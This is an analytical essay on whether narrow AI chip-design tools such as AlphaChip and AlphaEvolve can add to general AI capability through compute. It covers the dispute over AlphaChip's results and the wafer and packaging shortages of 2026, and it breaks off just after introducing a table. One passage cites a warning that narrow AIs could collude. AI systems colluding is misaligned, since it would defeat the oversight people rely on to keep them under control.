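# Compute as a shared input: how gains from narrow chip-design AI can reach general AI

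## Chips, compute and the argument in five steps

Compute is the computing work available to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), or in chips of a stated performance. Developers need compute both to build a model and to use it, which is why the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, treats it as a key lever for governing AI in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

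Chips supply that compute, and AI now helps to design them. A program that only arranges circuits on silicon cannot hold a conversation or write software, but developers can use the resulting chips to train a model that does both. A narrow AI may therefore add to the abilities of a much more general one, though a factory must first make the chips, a company must pay for them and a data centre must run them.

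This matters because keeping AI narrow is a popular approach to safety. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a long essay against building superhuman general AI, counts systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable" among the least problematic kinds, and gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. A chip-design tool seems to belong in the same class, but whether it does depends on a chain of events mostly outside the tool.

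### What an accelerator does

Computers contain memory chips, which store information, and logic chips, which perform operations on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that logic chips vary in how specialised they are. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is a general-purpose chip. Accelerators are more specialised logic chips, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Familiar examples are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

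A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Running one mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists this parallel calculation among the main features of such chips. Another is low-precision arithmetic, in which the chip stores each number with fewer digits. This takes fewer transistors and does the network little harm. Designers also shorten the distance data travels between memory and logic. These choices make a chip fast at the calculations neural networks need but slow and inefficient at others.

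Arithmetic is only part of the job, however. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of specialised chips, sorts a network's operations by whatever holds them up. Some wait on the arithmetic units and some on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives. The rest are too small or too scattered to keep either busy, and for these the delay itself (latency) sets the pace. If r is the share of the work in each group and s is the factor by which a new chip speeds that group up, then

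speedup = 1 ÷ (r₁/s₁ + r₂/s₂ + r₃/s₃)

The article applies this to a move from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing (the numbers label generations of factory technology, with smaller numbers being newer). In its model, arithmetic becomes about 14.5 times faster while memory bandwidth stays the same. For a workload mix representing large language models, with 64% of the work in arithmetic, 26% in bandwidth and 10% in latency, the overall gain is about 2.9 times. A claim that a chip is "ten times better" therefore needs to include what it is better at and on which workload.

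### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. The software runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct one, and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs, which requires only the forward pass through the network.

In the breakdown that *Defying Moore* gives for ResNet50, an image classifier, the backward operations take about 57% of training time on Nvidia's A100 chip and 61% on the older V100. Apart from the backward operations, the article found that training and inference use similar kinds of operations. They differ more in when the developer pays for them, since a training run is paid for before anyone uses the model, while inference is paid for each time a user asks a question.

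### From specification to silicon

Chip design begins with a specification, which states what the chip must do, how it connects to other parts, and its targets for performance, power and area. Engineers turn this into an architecture and then write code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the chip's clock. Logic synthesis software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them but does not specify where the gates sit on the chip.

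Physical design supplies the geometry, and *OpenLayout* (2026), which presents an open platform for this work, divides it into five steps.

1. Floorplanning carves the chip's surface into regions for the large blocks and fixes the positions of the pins along the edge.
2. Power planning lays down a metal grid that feeds every region without letting the voltage sag or the wires wear out.
3. Placement gives each block and each small cell an exact position, keeping wires short and avoiding congestion.
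4. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that carries the clock's tick to all parts of the circuit at nearly the same moment.
5. Routing draws the remaining wires through the metal layers, within the factory's rules on spacing.

The steps depend heavily on each other. A poor floorplan restricts placement, and poor placement leaves too little slack for the clock and the wires. For this reason, engineers often repeat placement and routing many times, as *VeriLoC* (2025) notes. AlphaChip, the best-known narrow tool, works on physical design. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the tool's layouts went into three generations of TPU.

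Engineers check the design at every stage. They simulate the RTL code, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties, and they confirm that the netlist still does what the code did. After layout, they check that the chip meets its timing requirements, that it follows the factory's rules and that the drawn circuit matches the intended one. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification accounts for 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. It also cites an industry survey in which projects at their peak averaged more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, with the designers also spending around half their time on verification. A missed fault can force the company to remake the chip.

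Once the design passes, the company signs it off and sends the files to the factory, a step called tape-out. The chip is then fabricated, packaged and tested before engineers try it out. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time from RTL to a working chip at about 18 months.

### Narrow, general, fungible

A narrow tool here means an AI system that performs one kind of task and cannot act outside it. This is close to common usage. Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines narrow AI as AI trained for one task or family of tasks, and lists chess programs and the protein-structure system AlphaFold as examples. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the term for AI whose functions stay within particular domains. A general model, such as a current frontier language model, performs many kinds of task, including some that its developers never trained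 it for.

An AI system can be "narrow" in two ways. A developer can limit what it is able to work out, for instance by training it only on data about one task, or limit what it is able to do, for instance by connecting it only to the controls of a car. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats these as separate measures that can be combined. A placement tool normally has both limits, since it is competent only at circuit layouts and its only output is a set of coordinates.

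Many AI tools used in chip design don't meet this definition. Zheng and colleagues, for example, survey large language models that write test programs, find bugs and operate other design software. These models are general, and using them for a narrow job doesn't make them narrow tools. It is unsurprising that a general system can contribute to general AI by improving a chip, so the argument is interesting only for tools that are themselves narrow.

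A good is fungible when a unit obtained for one purpose can serve another with little or no loss of value. Electricity is fungible because a kilowatt-hour bought for the refrigerator will run a lamp equally well. Prescription glasses are not, since a pair made for one person is nearly useless to someone else. Many goods fall somewhere in between, and for these it matters how much value they lose when moved from one use to another.

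The last distinction is between the tool level, which covers what one AI tool can do by itself, and the system level, which covers what the whole arrangement of tools, chips, firms and models can produce. Capability can differ between the two levels. In *Engineering the future*, for example, Keep The Future Human proposes composite systems that are general and highly capable as wholes, under human control, though no component comes near general intelligence. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise describes how many specialised AI services could together provide general capability, with no single general agent at the centre.

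Researchers disagree about whether one can judge safety from a model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of this but argues that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model. For a chip-design tool, the model-level question is whether the program could do harm on its own, while the question about its use is how it would affect AI in general once chip companies have it.

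### The five premises

Writers who connect chip design to general AI usually do so briefly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the argument in a few sentences: AI does the research work of semiconductor companies, the chips get better, and developers who train or run models on those chips get more capable AI. When the argument starts from a narrow chip-design tool and each step is stated separately, it has five premises.

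1. A narrow tool improves chip designs.
2. The improvement becomes installed compute.
3. That compute can serve general models.
4. Its owners spend it on general models.
5. The extra compute makes those models more capable.

The comparison in Premise 1 should be with the design that engineers would have made without the tool. The previous generation of chip is the wrong baseline because the new chip would have beaten it anyway. The improvement, or design gain, may be in speed, energy use, area, cost or the time needed to finish the design. The tool need not design a whole chip. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) includes GPU circuits designed by AI among its cases of systems that excel at narrow tasks improving the inputs to other AI.

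Premise 2 covers the steps that turn a finished design, which is a set of files, into working machines in a data centre with power and network connections. Forethought expects that fitting new technology into factories and producing a stock of new chips would take many months. The premise is also partly economic. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, starts from the observation that hardware innovation lowers the price of compute, so the same budget buys more.

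Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is about what the hardware can do, which an engineer could settle with measurements, while premise 4 is about what people choose to do with it, which the hardware doesn't determine. A company may own chips that would train a language model well and use them to rank advertisements. Some intentions are public. Ricursive Intelligence (2025), a start-up, says it wants AI to design the chips that train better AI.

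Premise 5 links compute to capability, meaning the range of tasks a model can perform and how well it performs them. Pilz and colleagues describe a "performance effect", in which cheaper and more efficient compute raises the performance developers can reach. The argument ends there, whereas Forethought's version adds a feedback loop in which the better AI is then used to work on the next chips. None of the five premises depends on this loop.

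The links in the argument multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool improves a chip by 10%. Half of that gain carries over to installed compute, 80% of the added compute suits general models, and the owners use half of the suitable part for them. General models then receive extra compute equal to 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2% of the original stock. They receive some extra compute unless one of the factors is zero.

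### Two conclusions

The weaker conclusion, that a narrow tool can raise general capability, follows if all five premises hold to some degree for the same tool and the same chips. It leaves open how large the effect is and whether the extra capability does harm. Drexler reached a similar conclusion by a different argument when he wrote that AI services "would lower barriers to the development of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He had in mind advanced services that can build AI systems and so provide the ability to build a general one, whereas the narrow tool in the five-step argument contributes only hardware.

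The stronger conclusion is that the tool's narrowness therefore gives no protection at the system level. To see what the "therefore" requires, imagine two worlds. In one, a narrow tool produces a set of chip designs. In the other, a general model produces exactly the same designs. Factories make the same chips from them, and the same owners put the chips to the same uses. If narrowness protects at all, the first world should be safer than the second. The five premises cannot settle whether it is, because they describe a route that is identical in both. The stronger conclusion needs a sixth premise:

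6. An AI that designs chips adds to danger at the system level only through the compute that its designs yield.

Under premise 6, equal compute means equal danger, whether the designer is narrow or general. Without it, the general designer might also pose dangers unrelated to the quality of its chips. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a reason to think so. It says that limits on a narrow agent's capabilities may make the risk of losing control of it small enough for people to operate it safely, although it also warns that narrow AIs could collude. A defender of the stronger conclusion could concede that other dangers exist but argue that they are trivial compared with the effect of the compute. That would support "almost no protection", but premise 6 would then be a claim about relative size, which needs evidence about both routes.

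## What AI design tools have added to chips

Premise 1 is that a narrow tool improves chip designs compared with what engineers would have produced without it. Google has used the output of two AI tools in its TPUs. AlphaChip only arranges circuit components, while AlphaEvolve rewrites many kinds of code, including the code that describes circuits. Google's engineers clearly use both tools, but it is much harder to establish how much they improve the chips.

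### How AlphaChip lays out a block

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, each a module such as a memory subsystem or a control unit (VentureBeat, 2021). AlphaChip works on one block at a time. A block contains some large components called macros, such as memory arrays, and far more tiny standard cells, including logic gates. Ariane, an open-source processor that researchers often use as a test, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells.

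The tool receives the block's netlist as a graph, with components as points and wires as lines between them. A graph neural network processes it, so the network's representation of each component reflects what that component connects to. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) describe the remaining steps in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

1. The software divides the empty area into a grid. It also bundles the standard cells into several hundred clusters, so that it doesn't have to position each cell separately.
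2. The neural network picks a grid cell for one macro, then for the next, until it has placed them all.
3. A simpler method, called force-directed placement, settles the clusters around the macros.
4. The software scores the complete layout, and the network receives that score as its reward.

The score combines three quantities, and lower is better for each:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

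Cheng and colleagues used these weights, partly on advice from Google engineers. Density is how tightly the components are packed, and congestion is how many wires need the same space. The reward is the cost with its sign reversed. The figures for wire length, density and congestion are quick estimates, or proxies. An engineer learns a block's real wire length, speed and power use only after other software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

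AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning. The network tries a layout, gets a score, and adjusts its parameters so that choices that scored well become more likely, without ever being shown a correct layout. Google first trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and data buffers, so that it doesn't start from nothing on each new block. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who all helped create AlphaChip, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that on Ariane a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

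### What Google has published about the gain

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced the tool in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). They claimed that it took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area.

Goldie and colleagues say that Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021, and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. Google also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose data-centre CPU. Google has charted the average wire length in the TPU layouts against that in layouts by its own engineers. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* gives the reductions as 3.2% for the v5e and 6.2% for Trillium.

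Those percentages describe one property of some of the blocks. They may also overstate AlphaChip's benefit if the chart leaves out blocks where engineers preferred another layout. Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip's layouts have yielded "higher-performance chips", but its account includes no figures for the speed, power use or cost of a whole TPU.

Goldie and colleagues describe Google's most direct comparison, a blind internal study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placement program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The study's design looks sound and it used real blocks, but nobody outside Google can repeat it because the layouts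 haven't been released.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng and colleagues first tested the method in 2023 and found that older approaches did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had severely weakened their tool. They said Cheng's team had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. They also said the team had used 26 processes to gather experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* work, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. In their view, the team had also stopped training too early and had tested designs in 45- and 12-nanometre technology, when Google's work was at 7 nanometres and below.

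A 2024 review of the evidence by Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the design-software company Synopsys, alleged irreproducible practices, cherry-picking and probable leakage of test data into training, according to Goldie and colleagues, who deny all of it. Markov ran no new experiments. He relied on the *Nature* paper, the 2023 test and *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished study from inside Google which found that simulated annealing, a much older technique, beat AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote that study without disclosing it in his review, and that a Google committee had found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. *Nature* investigated the original paper and in September 2024 published an addendum rather than a correction.

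The best public evidence on whether the tool works better than the alternatives is the second round of experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which a journal accepted after peer review in December 2025. They started from Google's own pre-trained network, doubled the recommended length of training, raised the number of experience-gathering processes to 256 and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They kept to 8 GPUs, citing an earlier Google paper that recommends such a setup. On Google's public version of Ariane, their AlphaChip run reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's own repository, which is a good sign that they were running the tool properly.

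The main method compared with AlphaChip was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid settling on one that small changes can't improve. Across nine test cases (three designs, each in three technologies), simulated annealing did better than pre-trained AlphaChip on the proxy cost in six and on final wire length in seven. AlphaChip did better on total timing in more than half of the nine cases. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with larger designs.

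The table gives the results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in an academic 7-nanometre technology. Timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late across the circuit. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Final wire length | Power | Timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.88 m | 1,569 mW | 1,449 ns |
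| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 m | 1,547 mW | 425 ns |
| RePlAce (academic program) | 1.145 | 6.72 m | 1,540 mW | 590 ns |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.52 m | 1,536 mW | 357 ns |

A commercial placement program from Cadence did better still on wire length, at 6.10 metres, and on timing, at 240 nanoseconds. On the 45-nanometre version of the same design, the researchers counted fewer than 3 CPU-hours for the Cadence program, compared with 896 for annealing and 21,507 for AlphaChip.

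The human layout has the worst proxy cost in the table and the best result in every other column. AlphaChip trains on the proxy, so this is a problem for the method as well as for its results on BlackParrot. Cheng and colleagues tested the link on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The proxy cost correlated at 0.32 with power and at 0.09 with total timing. Goldie and colleagues, replying to a similar result in the 2023 test, said that a weak link is normal in machine learning, since language models also train on a noisy proxy when they learn to predict the next word. They also objected that the test had kept only layouts with low proxy costs. The objection is fair, because narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation. The newer test has a similar cut-off, but engineers choosing between good layouts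 also work within that range.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how much power shorter wires save. In the table, the human layout has 27% less wire than AlphaChip's and uses 2% less power. On one other design, the Cadence layout had 17% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 0.2% less power. On another, it had 14% less wire and used 8% less power. If ratios like these held for TPUs, the 6.2% reduction in wire length in Trillium would save between almost nothing and about 3.5% of the power used by the blocks concerned. Google's blocks may behave differently, but the published wire lengths give no reason to expect a large gain for the whole chip.

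Both sides may have reported their results correctly. Google trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks and then used it on more TPU blocks, whereas Cheng and colleagues ran it on other kinds of processors. The main comparison also leaves out a newer option, which AlphaChip's creators now recommend, that uses a better program to place the standard cells. A team inside Google has replicated the *Nature* results, but as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction in any journal or conference. Everyone in the dispute also has a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own work, Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper claimed to beat, and Markov's employer sells competing software.

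Google's continued use of the layouts is some evidence in their favour. Markov suggested that the company might be accepting inferior layouts to support its research. Goldie and colleagues reply that Google cares far more about a multi-billion-dollar chip project than about a paper, and that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust. This seems right, and it makes it unlikely that the layouts are bad. But it doesn't show that they are better than what the best alternative program would have produced, which is the comparison that matters for premise 1.

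The premise would partly hold even if AlphaChip were completely outperformed, because a placement program that beats it is also narrow. The Cadence program's layouts used less wire than those of human experts in all nine test cases. It is unclear whether AI deserves credit for that, and Goldie and colleagues point out that closed commercial software might have borrowed their ideas. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested releases of the program that predate the *Nature* paper. On a 7-nanometre Ariane, these also used less wire than AlphaChip.

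### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches for better code by trial and selection. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that can change, and writes a test that scores any version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The software puts some earlier versions and their scores into a prompt, and Google's Gemini language models propose edits. The software then runs and scores each edited program and saves the promising ones in a database, from which the next round starts. Bad suggestions do little harm because they fail the test.

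Google used this process on a TPU circuit that performs arithmetic for matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the circuit's code in Verilog, a standard hardware description language, and removed unnecessary bits. The new version had to pass verification that it still gave the same answers. The announcement also lists several software improvements.

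| What AlphaEvolve improved | Type | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Hardware | No size given |
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Software | 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute recovered |
| Matrix-multiplication routine for Gemini | Software | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a GPU routine for language models | Software | Up to 32.5% faster |

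Every figure in the table is therefore for software. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says in it that Google integrated one of the system's circuits "directly into the silicon" of those chips. This may be the same circuit as in the 2025 announcement. Neither announcement gives the area, power or time that the change saves. One arithmetic circuit could be a small part of a chip, or it could be repeated thousands of times across it.

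The software results still matter to the wider argument because they get more work out of chips Google already has, without waiting for new ones to be made. They also show how a large speedup in one routine can produce a small overall saving. If a routine takes up a share r of training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves r × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19r. A total saving of 1% then means that the routine accounted for only about 5% of training time. The same arithmetic applies to a better circuit in one part of a chip.

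### Whether AlphaEvolve is a narrow tool

AlphaEvolve is not narrow by the definition used here. Novikov and colleagues call it "general-purpose", and they applied it to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. Google has since used it on genetic sequencing and electricity grids. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) describes it as a service for businesses, with uses in drug discovery, logistics and finance, and Google Cloud reports that the retailer Coolblue has used it to forecast demand.

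AlphaEvolve gets its ideas from Gemini, which is a general model even when the task is narrow. Each run is arguably narrow, because the user decides which lines of code AlphaEvolve can edit and what counts as success, and it works only on problems where a program can grade the answers.

This generality also seems to be part of why AlphaEvolve works. Novikov and colleagues found that its results improved as the language model behind it improved, whereas FunSearch, their earlier system, got no benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve also outdid AlphaTensor, an older Google DeepMind system that specialised in finding ways to multiply matrices. So someone arguing from narrow tools can't count the TPU circuit as evidence for premise 1.

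A language model trained for chip design alone would be a better example. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to build one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team plans to specialise a general-purpose model with chip data and has completed several components. It expects the system to surpass human designers eventually, but at the time of the paper the project was still in the first of three planned phases.

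### Layout, speed of design and architecture

Design tools can produce a better layout of the same circuit, finish the design sooner, or find a better architecture, which is the choice of what the chip contains and how its parts work together.

Public evidence of gains in layout comes from AlphaChip, a narrow tool used in designing real products, with reported wire length reductions of 3.2% and 6.2%. This evidence is modest and disputed, and wire length is an intermediate measure. AlphaEvolve's circuit is a similar gain because it does the same job with less hardware, but AlphaEvolve changed the logic rather than the positions of the components.

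A faster design cycle can make a chip available earlier, though it doesn't make the chip itself better. Suppose, for illustration, that accelerators double in performance every two years. If every design were ready one month sooner, and factories kept up, the newest chip on any given date would be about 3% faster (2 to the power of 1/24 is about 1.03). That could be as valuable as the layout gain.

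The evidence that AI shortens the chip-design cycle covers only individual steps. Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, however, human experts needed less than 12 hours per design, while pre-trained AlphaChip ran for 36 hours or more. Verification also takes up much of the schedule, so a quicker layout may not mean an earlier chip. Neither Google DeepMind nor Goldie and colleagues say how much sooner any TPU was finished because of AlphaChip. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria say that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the design" of TPUs by finding more efficient circuits, but a more efficient circuit is evidence of a better design and doesn't show that the design took less time.

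Accelerators first gained their advantage over ordinary processors through architecture, so a tool that improved architecture might do far more than one that shortens wires. The evidence for such tools comes from research. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new features for an open-source processor. The modified processor was substantially faster, stayed within limits on area and clock frequency, and correctly ran a standard suite of more than 25 trillion instructions. Cui and colleagues also say that most demonstrations of AI in this field have so far been isolated and small in scale. Google DeepMind has reported the closest thing to an industrial example. Its AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache, a small fast memory, should discard, a task that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether those rules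 are for hardware or software.

Like AlphaEvolve, the agents that Cui and colleagues used are built on general language models. Zhang and colleagues write that existing automated tools typically handle only individual steps, such as synthesis and placement, and cannot fully automate the design of the logic. The evidence for architectural gains therefore comes from general systems, and AlphaChip, the narrow tool with the best public record, has shown a gain only in layout.

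## How a better design becomes installed compute

Premise 2 is that a better design becomes installed compute, meaning chips running in a data centre. Part of the gain can disappear, because a shortage of factory capacity, memory or electricity limits how much compute can be installed, however good the design is.

### From tape-out to a running machine

After tape-out, the factory makes a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. It then builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip. This usually takes several months. Technicians test the copies and discard the faulty ones. A smaller chip yields more working copies per wafer, because more copies fit and a stray defect ruins less of the wafer.

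An accelerator also needs fast memory close by, so a packaging plant mounts the working chips next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with very fine wiring. The best-known version of this process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's accelerators. Server makers assemble the packages into racks, and the data-centre operator connects the racks to power, cooling and the network.

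*Defying Moore* gives 18 months for getting from RTL to a working chip, but that period ends with the first samples, before mass production and installation. Installation can be quick, but only where a building with enough power already exists. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion* (2026) reports that large cloud companies had Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, running in production about a month after receiving them, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

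Factories take much longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. He estimated five to seven years for A14, a process due in 2028. Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years in advance, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

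These delays overlap, since a customer can design its chip while TSMC builds the factory, but they still limit how much a faster design process helps. A company that finishes its layout a month early may gain nothing if its wafers are booked for a later date. In the long run, it could still benefit by starting the design later, when it knows more about the models the chip will have to run.

Ricursive Intelligence aims to save much more time. Its co-founder Anna Goldie, who also helped create AlphaChip, says that designing a chip in a week, instead of six months to two years, would make custom chips worthwhile for many more uses. Infobae reports that the company has given no date for mass production and its designs must pass strict physical checks before a factory makes the chips.

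### The scarcest input sets the total

A simple model shows how much of a design gain gets through. Installed compute is the smallest of three quantities:

- wafers × performance per wafer
- power × performance per watt
- budget × performance per dollar

Wafer supply, power and budget each limit how much compute can be installed, and the lowest limit determines the total. If, for example, the available wafers would support 130 units of compute, the budget 120 and the available power 100, only 100 units can be installed.

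| Design change | Wafer limit | Power limit | Budget limit | Installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 10% more per wafer | 143 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 10% more per watt | 130 | 110 | 120 | 110 |
| 30% more per watt | 130 | 130 | 120 | 120 |

The 10% gain per wafer adds no installed compute because there is no power for the extra chips. A 10% gain per watt adds the full 10%. A 30% gain per watt adds only 20%, because the budget runs out at that point.

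Real design changes often ease several limits at once. A chip that is 10% faster at the same size, power and price provides 10% more compute per wafer, per watt and per dollar, so installed compute rises by 10% whichever of these is the limit. Engineers can also trade power savings for speed. TSMC says that A14 will offer either 10–15% more speed at the same power or 25–30% less power at the same speed, compared with its 2-nanometre process. Those gains come from manufacturing, but a designer who saves power through a better layout can make a similar trade. Saving power is therefore still useful when wafers are scarce, although at A14's rate each 1% of power saved gives less than 0.5% more speed.

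The model also represents the world as a single buyer. In practice, one company may be short of power while another can't get enough chips. If the first company gets more out of each wafer, it can order fewer wafers, and the factory can sell the rest to the second company. The gain may then add to the world's compute even if the first company's own compute doesn't grow.

When wafers are scarce, their price tends to rise until buyers can only just afford the available supply, so the budget limit falls towards the wafer limit. A gain in performance per wafer then raises both limits, since each wafer provides more compute for the same money. Suppliers may take much of the financial benefit by raising prices, but the extra compute still exists.

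### How a gain in one part shrinks

A large gain in one part of a chip becomes a small gain for the whole chip, as happened with AlphaEvolve's software routines, and the percentage falls again between the chip and the data centre. Suppose a tool cuts the energy use of a circuit by 20%. The circuit accounts for 5% of the chip's energy, and chips account for 60% of the site's power, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment. These numbers are illustrative. The saving is

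0.20 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 0.6% of site power

If power limits how much compute the operator can run, the saving makes room for about 0.6% more. AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU arithmetic circuit is an improvement of this kind, though Google hasn't said how large it was. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong et al., 2026) states that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. Even an arithmetic circuit that used no energy would then save less than half of the total.

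The same calculation works for AlphaChip. The most favourable estimate from its published wire lengths was a saving of about 3.5% of the power used by the blocks it laid out. If those blocks used half the chip's power, which is a guess, and chips again used 60% of site power, the saving would be about 1% of site power.

If the supply of wafers limits how much compute can be installed, chip area matters instead of the site's power use. If a circuit covers 5% of the chip, shrinking it by 20% makes the chip 1% smaller, so about 1% more chips fit on a wafer.

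Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so 1% more compute from the same number of chips would be worth roughly $1 billion a quarter at Nvidia's prices. Gains of this size can easily justify the cost of a design tool, but they are small compared with the growth that comes from building more chips.

### What limited supply in late 2026

In late 2026, the main shortage seems to be of chips and their components, with electricity a more local problem. TSMC's management said in January that its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI and that the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier, according to Statementdog's Chinese-language summary of the earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

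The wafer shortage continued through the year. TSMC raised its output of 3-nanometre wafers to between 160,000 and 175,000 a month in the second quarter and still couldn't fully meet demand, as reported in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). New factories will take a while to help. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, gives the expected start of production for four 3-nanometre plants:

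- Tainan, in Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: third quarter of 2027
- a second new plant in Tainan: first half of 2028
- Japan: 2028

Until then, TSMC is converting equipment from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and trying to get more wafers out of its existing plants. It also said the supply of manufacturing equipment is tight.

TSMC said in July that packaging was also in short supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that by October the company's chief financial officer was promising enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet customers' needs. That promise is about future supply and doesn't show that the shortage is over.

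The evidence on memory comes from a buyer, Nvidia, whose commitments to purchase components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, which it attributed mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Companies sign such contracts when they expect memory to be hard to get, but the contracts don't measure how scarce it is now. Nvidia also announced new suppliers for packaging and for substrates, the boards beneath the chips, and said that demand still exceeded supply. Several inputs may be close to their limits at once, in which case relieving one shortage would soon expose another.

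The case against electricity as the main limit rests heavily on evidence from TSMC. The company sent its own staff to check on construction and power at American data centres, and 张 reports that their findings were encouraging. TSMC has an interest in this conclusion, because it is spending $60–64 billion in 2026 on the assumption that customers will be able to power its chips. Even so, its customers keep asking for more chips than it can supply, which they would be unlikely to do if they had nowhere to run them. Individual sites can still be short of power.

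The most useful chip designs get more performance from whichever input limits supply, whether wafers or memory. AlphaChip helps little with either, because shorter wires mainly improve power and timing. At A14's ratio of power savings to speed gains, a 3.5% power saving could be traded for roughly 1.5% more speed, and only if the saving applied to the whole chip.

### How much past progress came from design

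Accelerators have improved partly through better designs and partly through better factories. A breakdown by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, suggests that much of the improvement did not come from factories, which leaves room for a good design tool to contribute. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) calculates that the inference performance of a single Nvidia GPU rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years, from the K20X of 2012 to the B200 of 2024.

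The table lists his factors, which multiply to 4,800. Because they multiply, the last column gives each factor's share in logarithms, as ln f ÷ ln 4,800 for a factor f.

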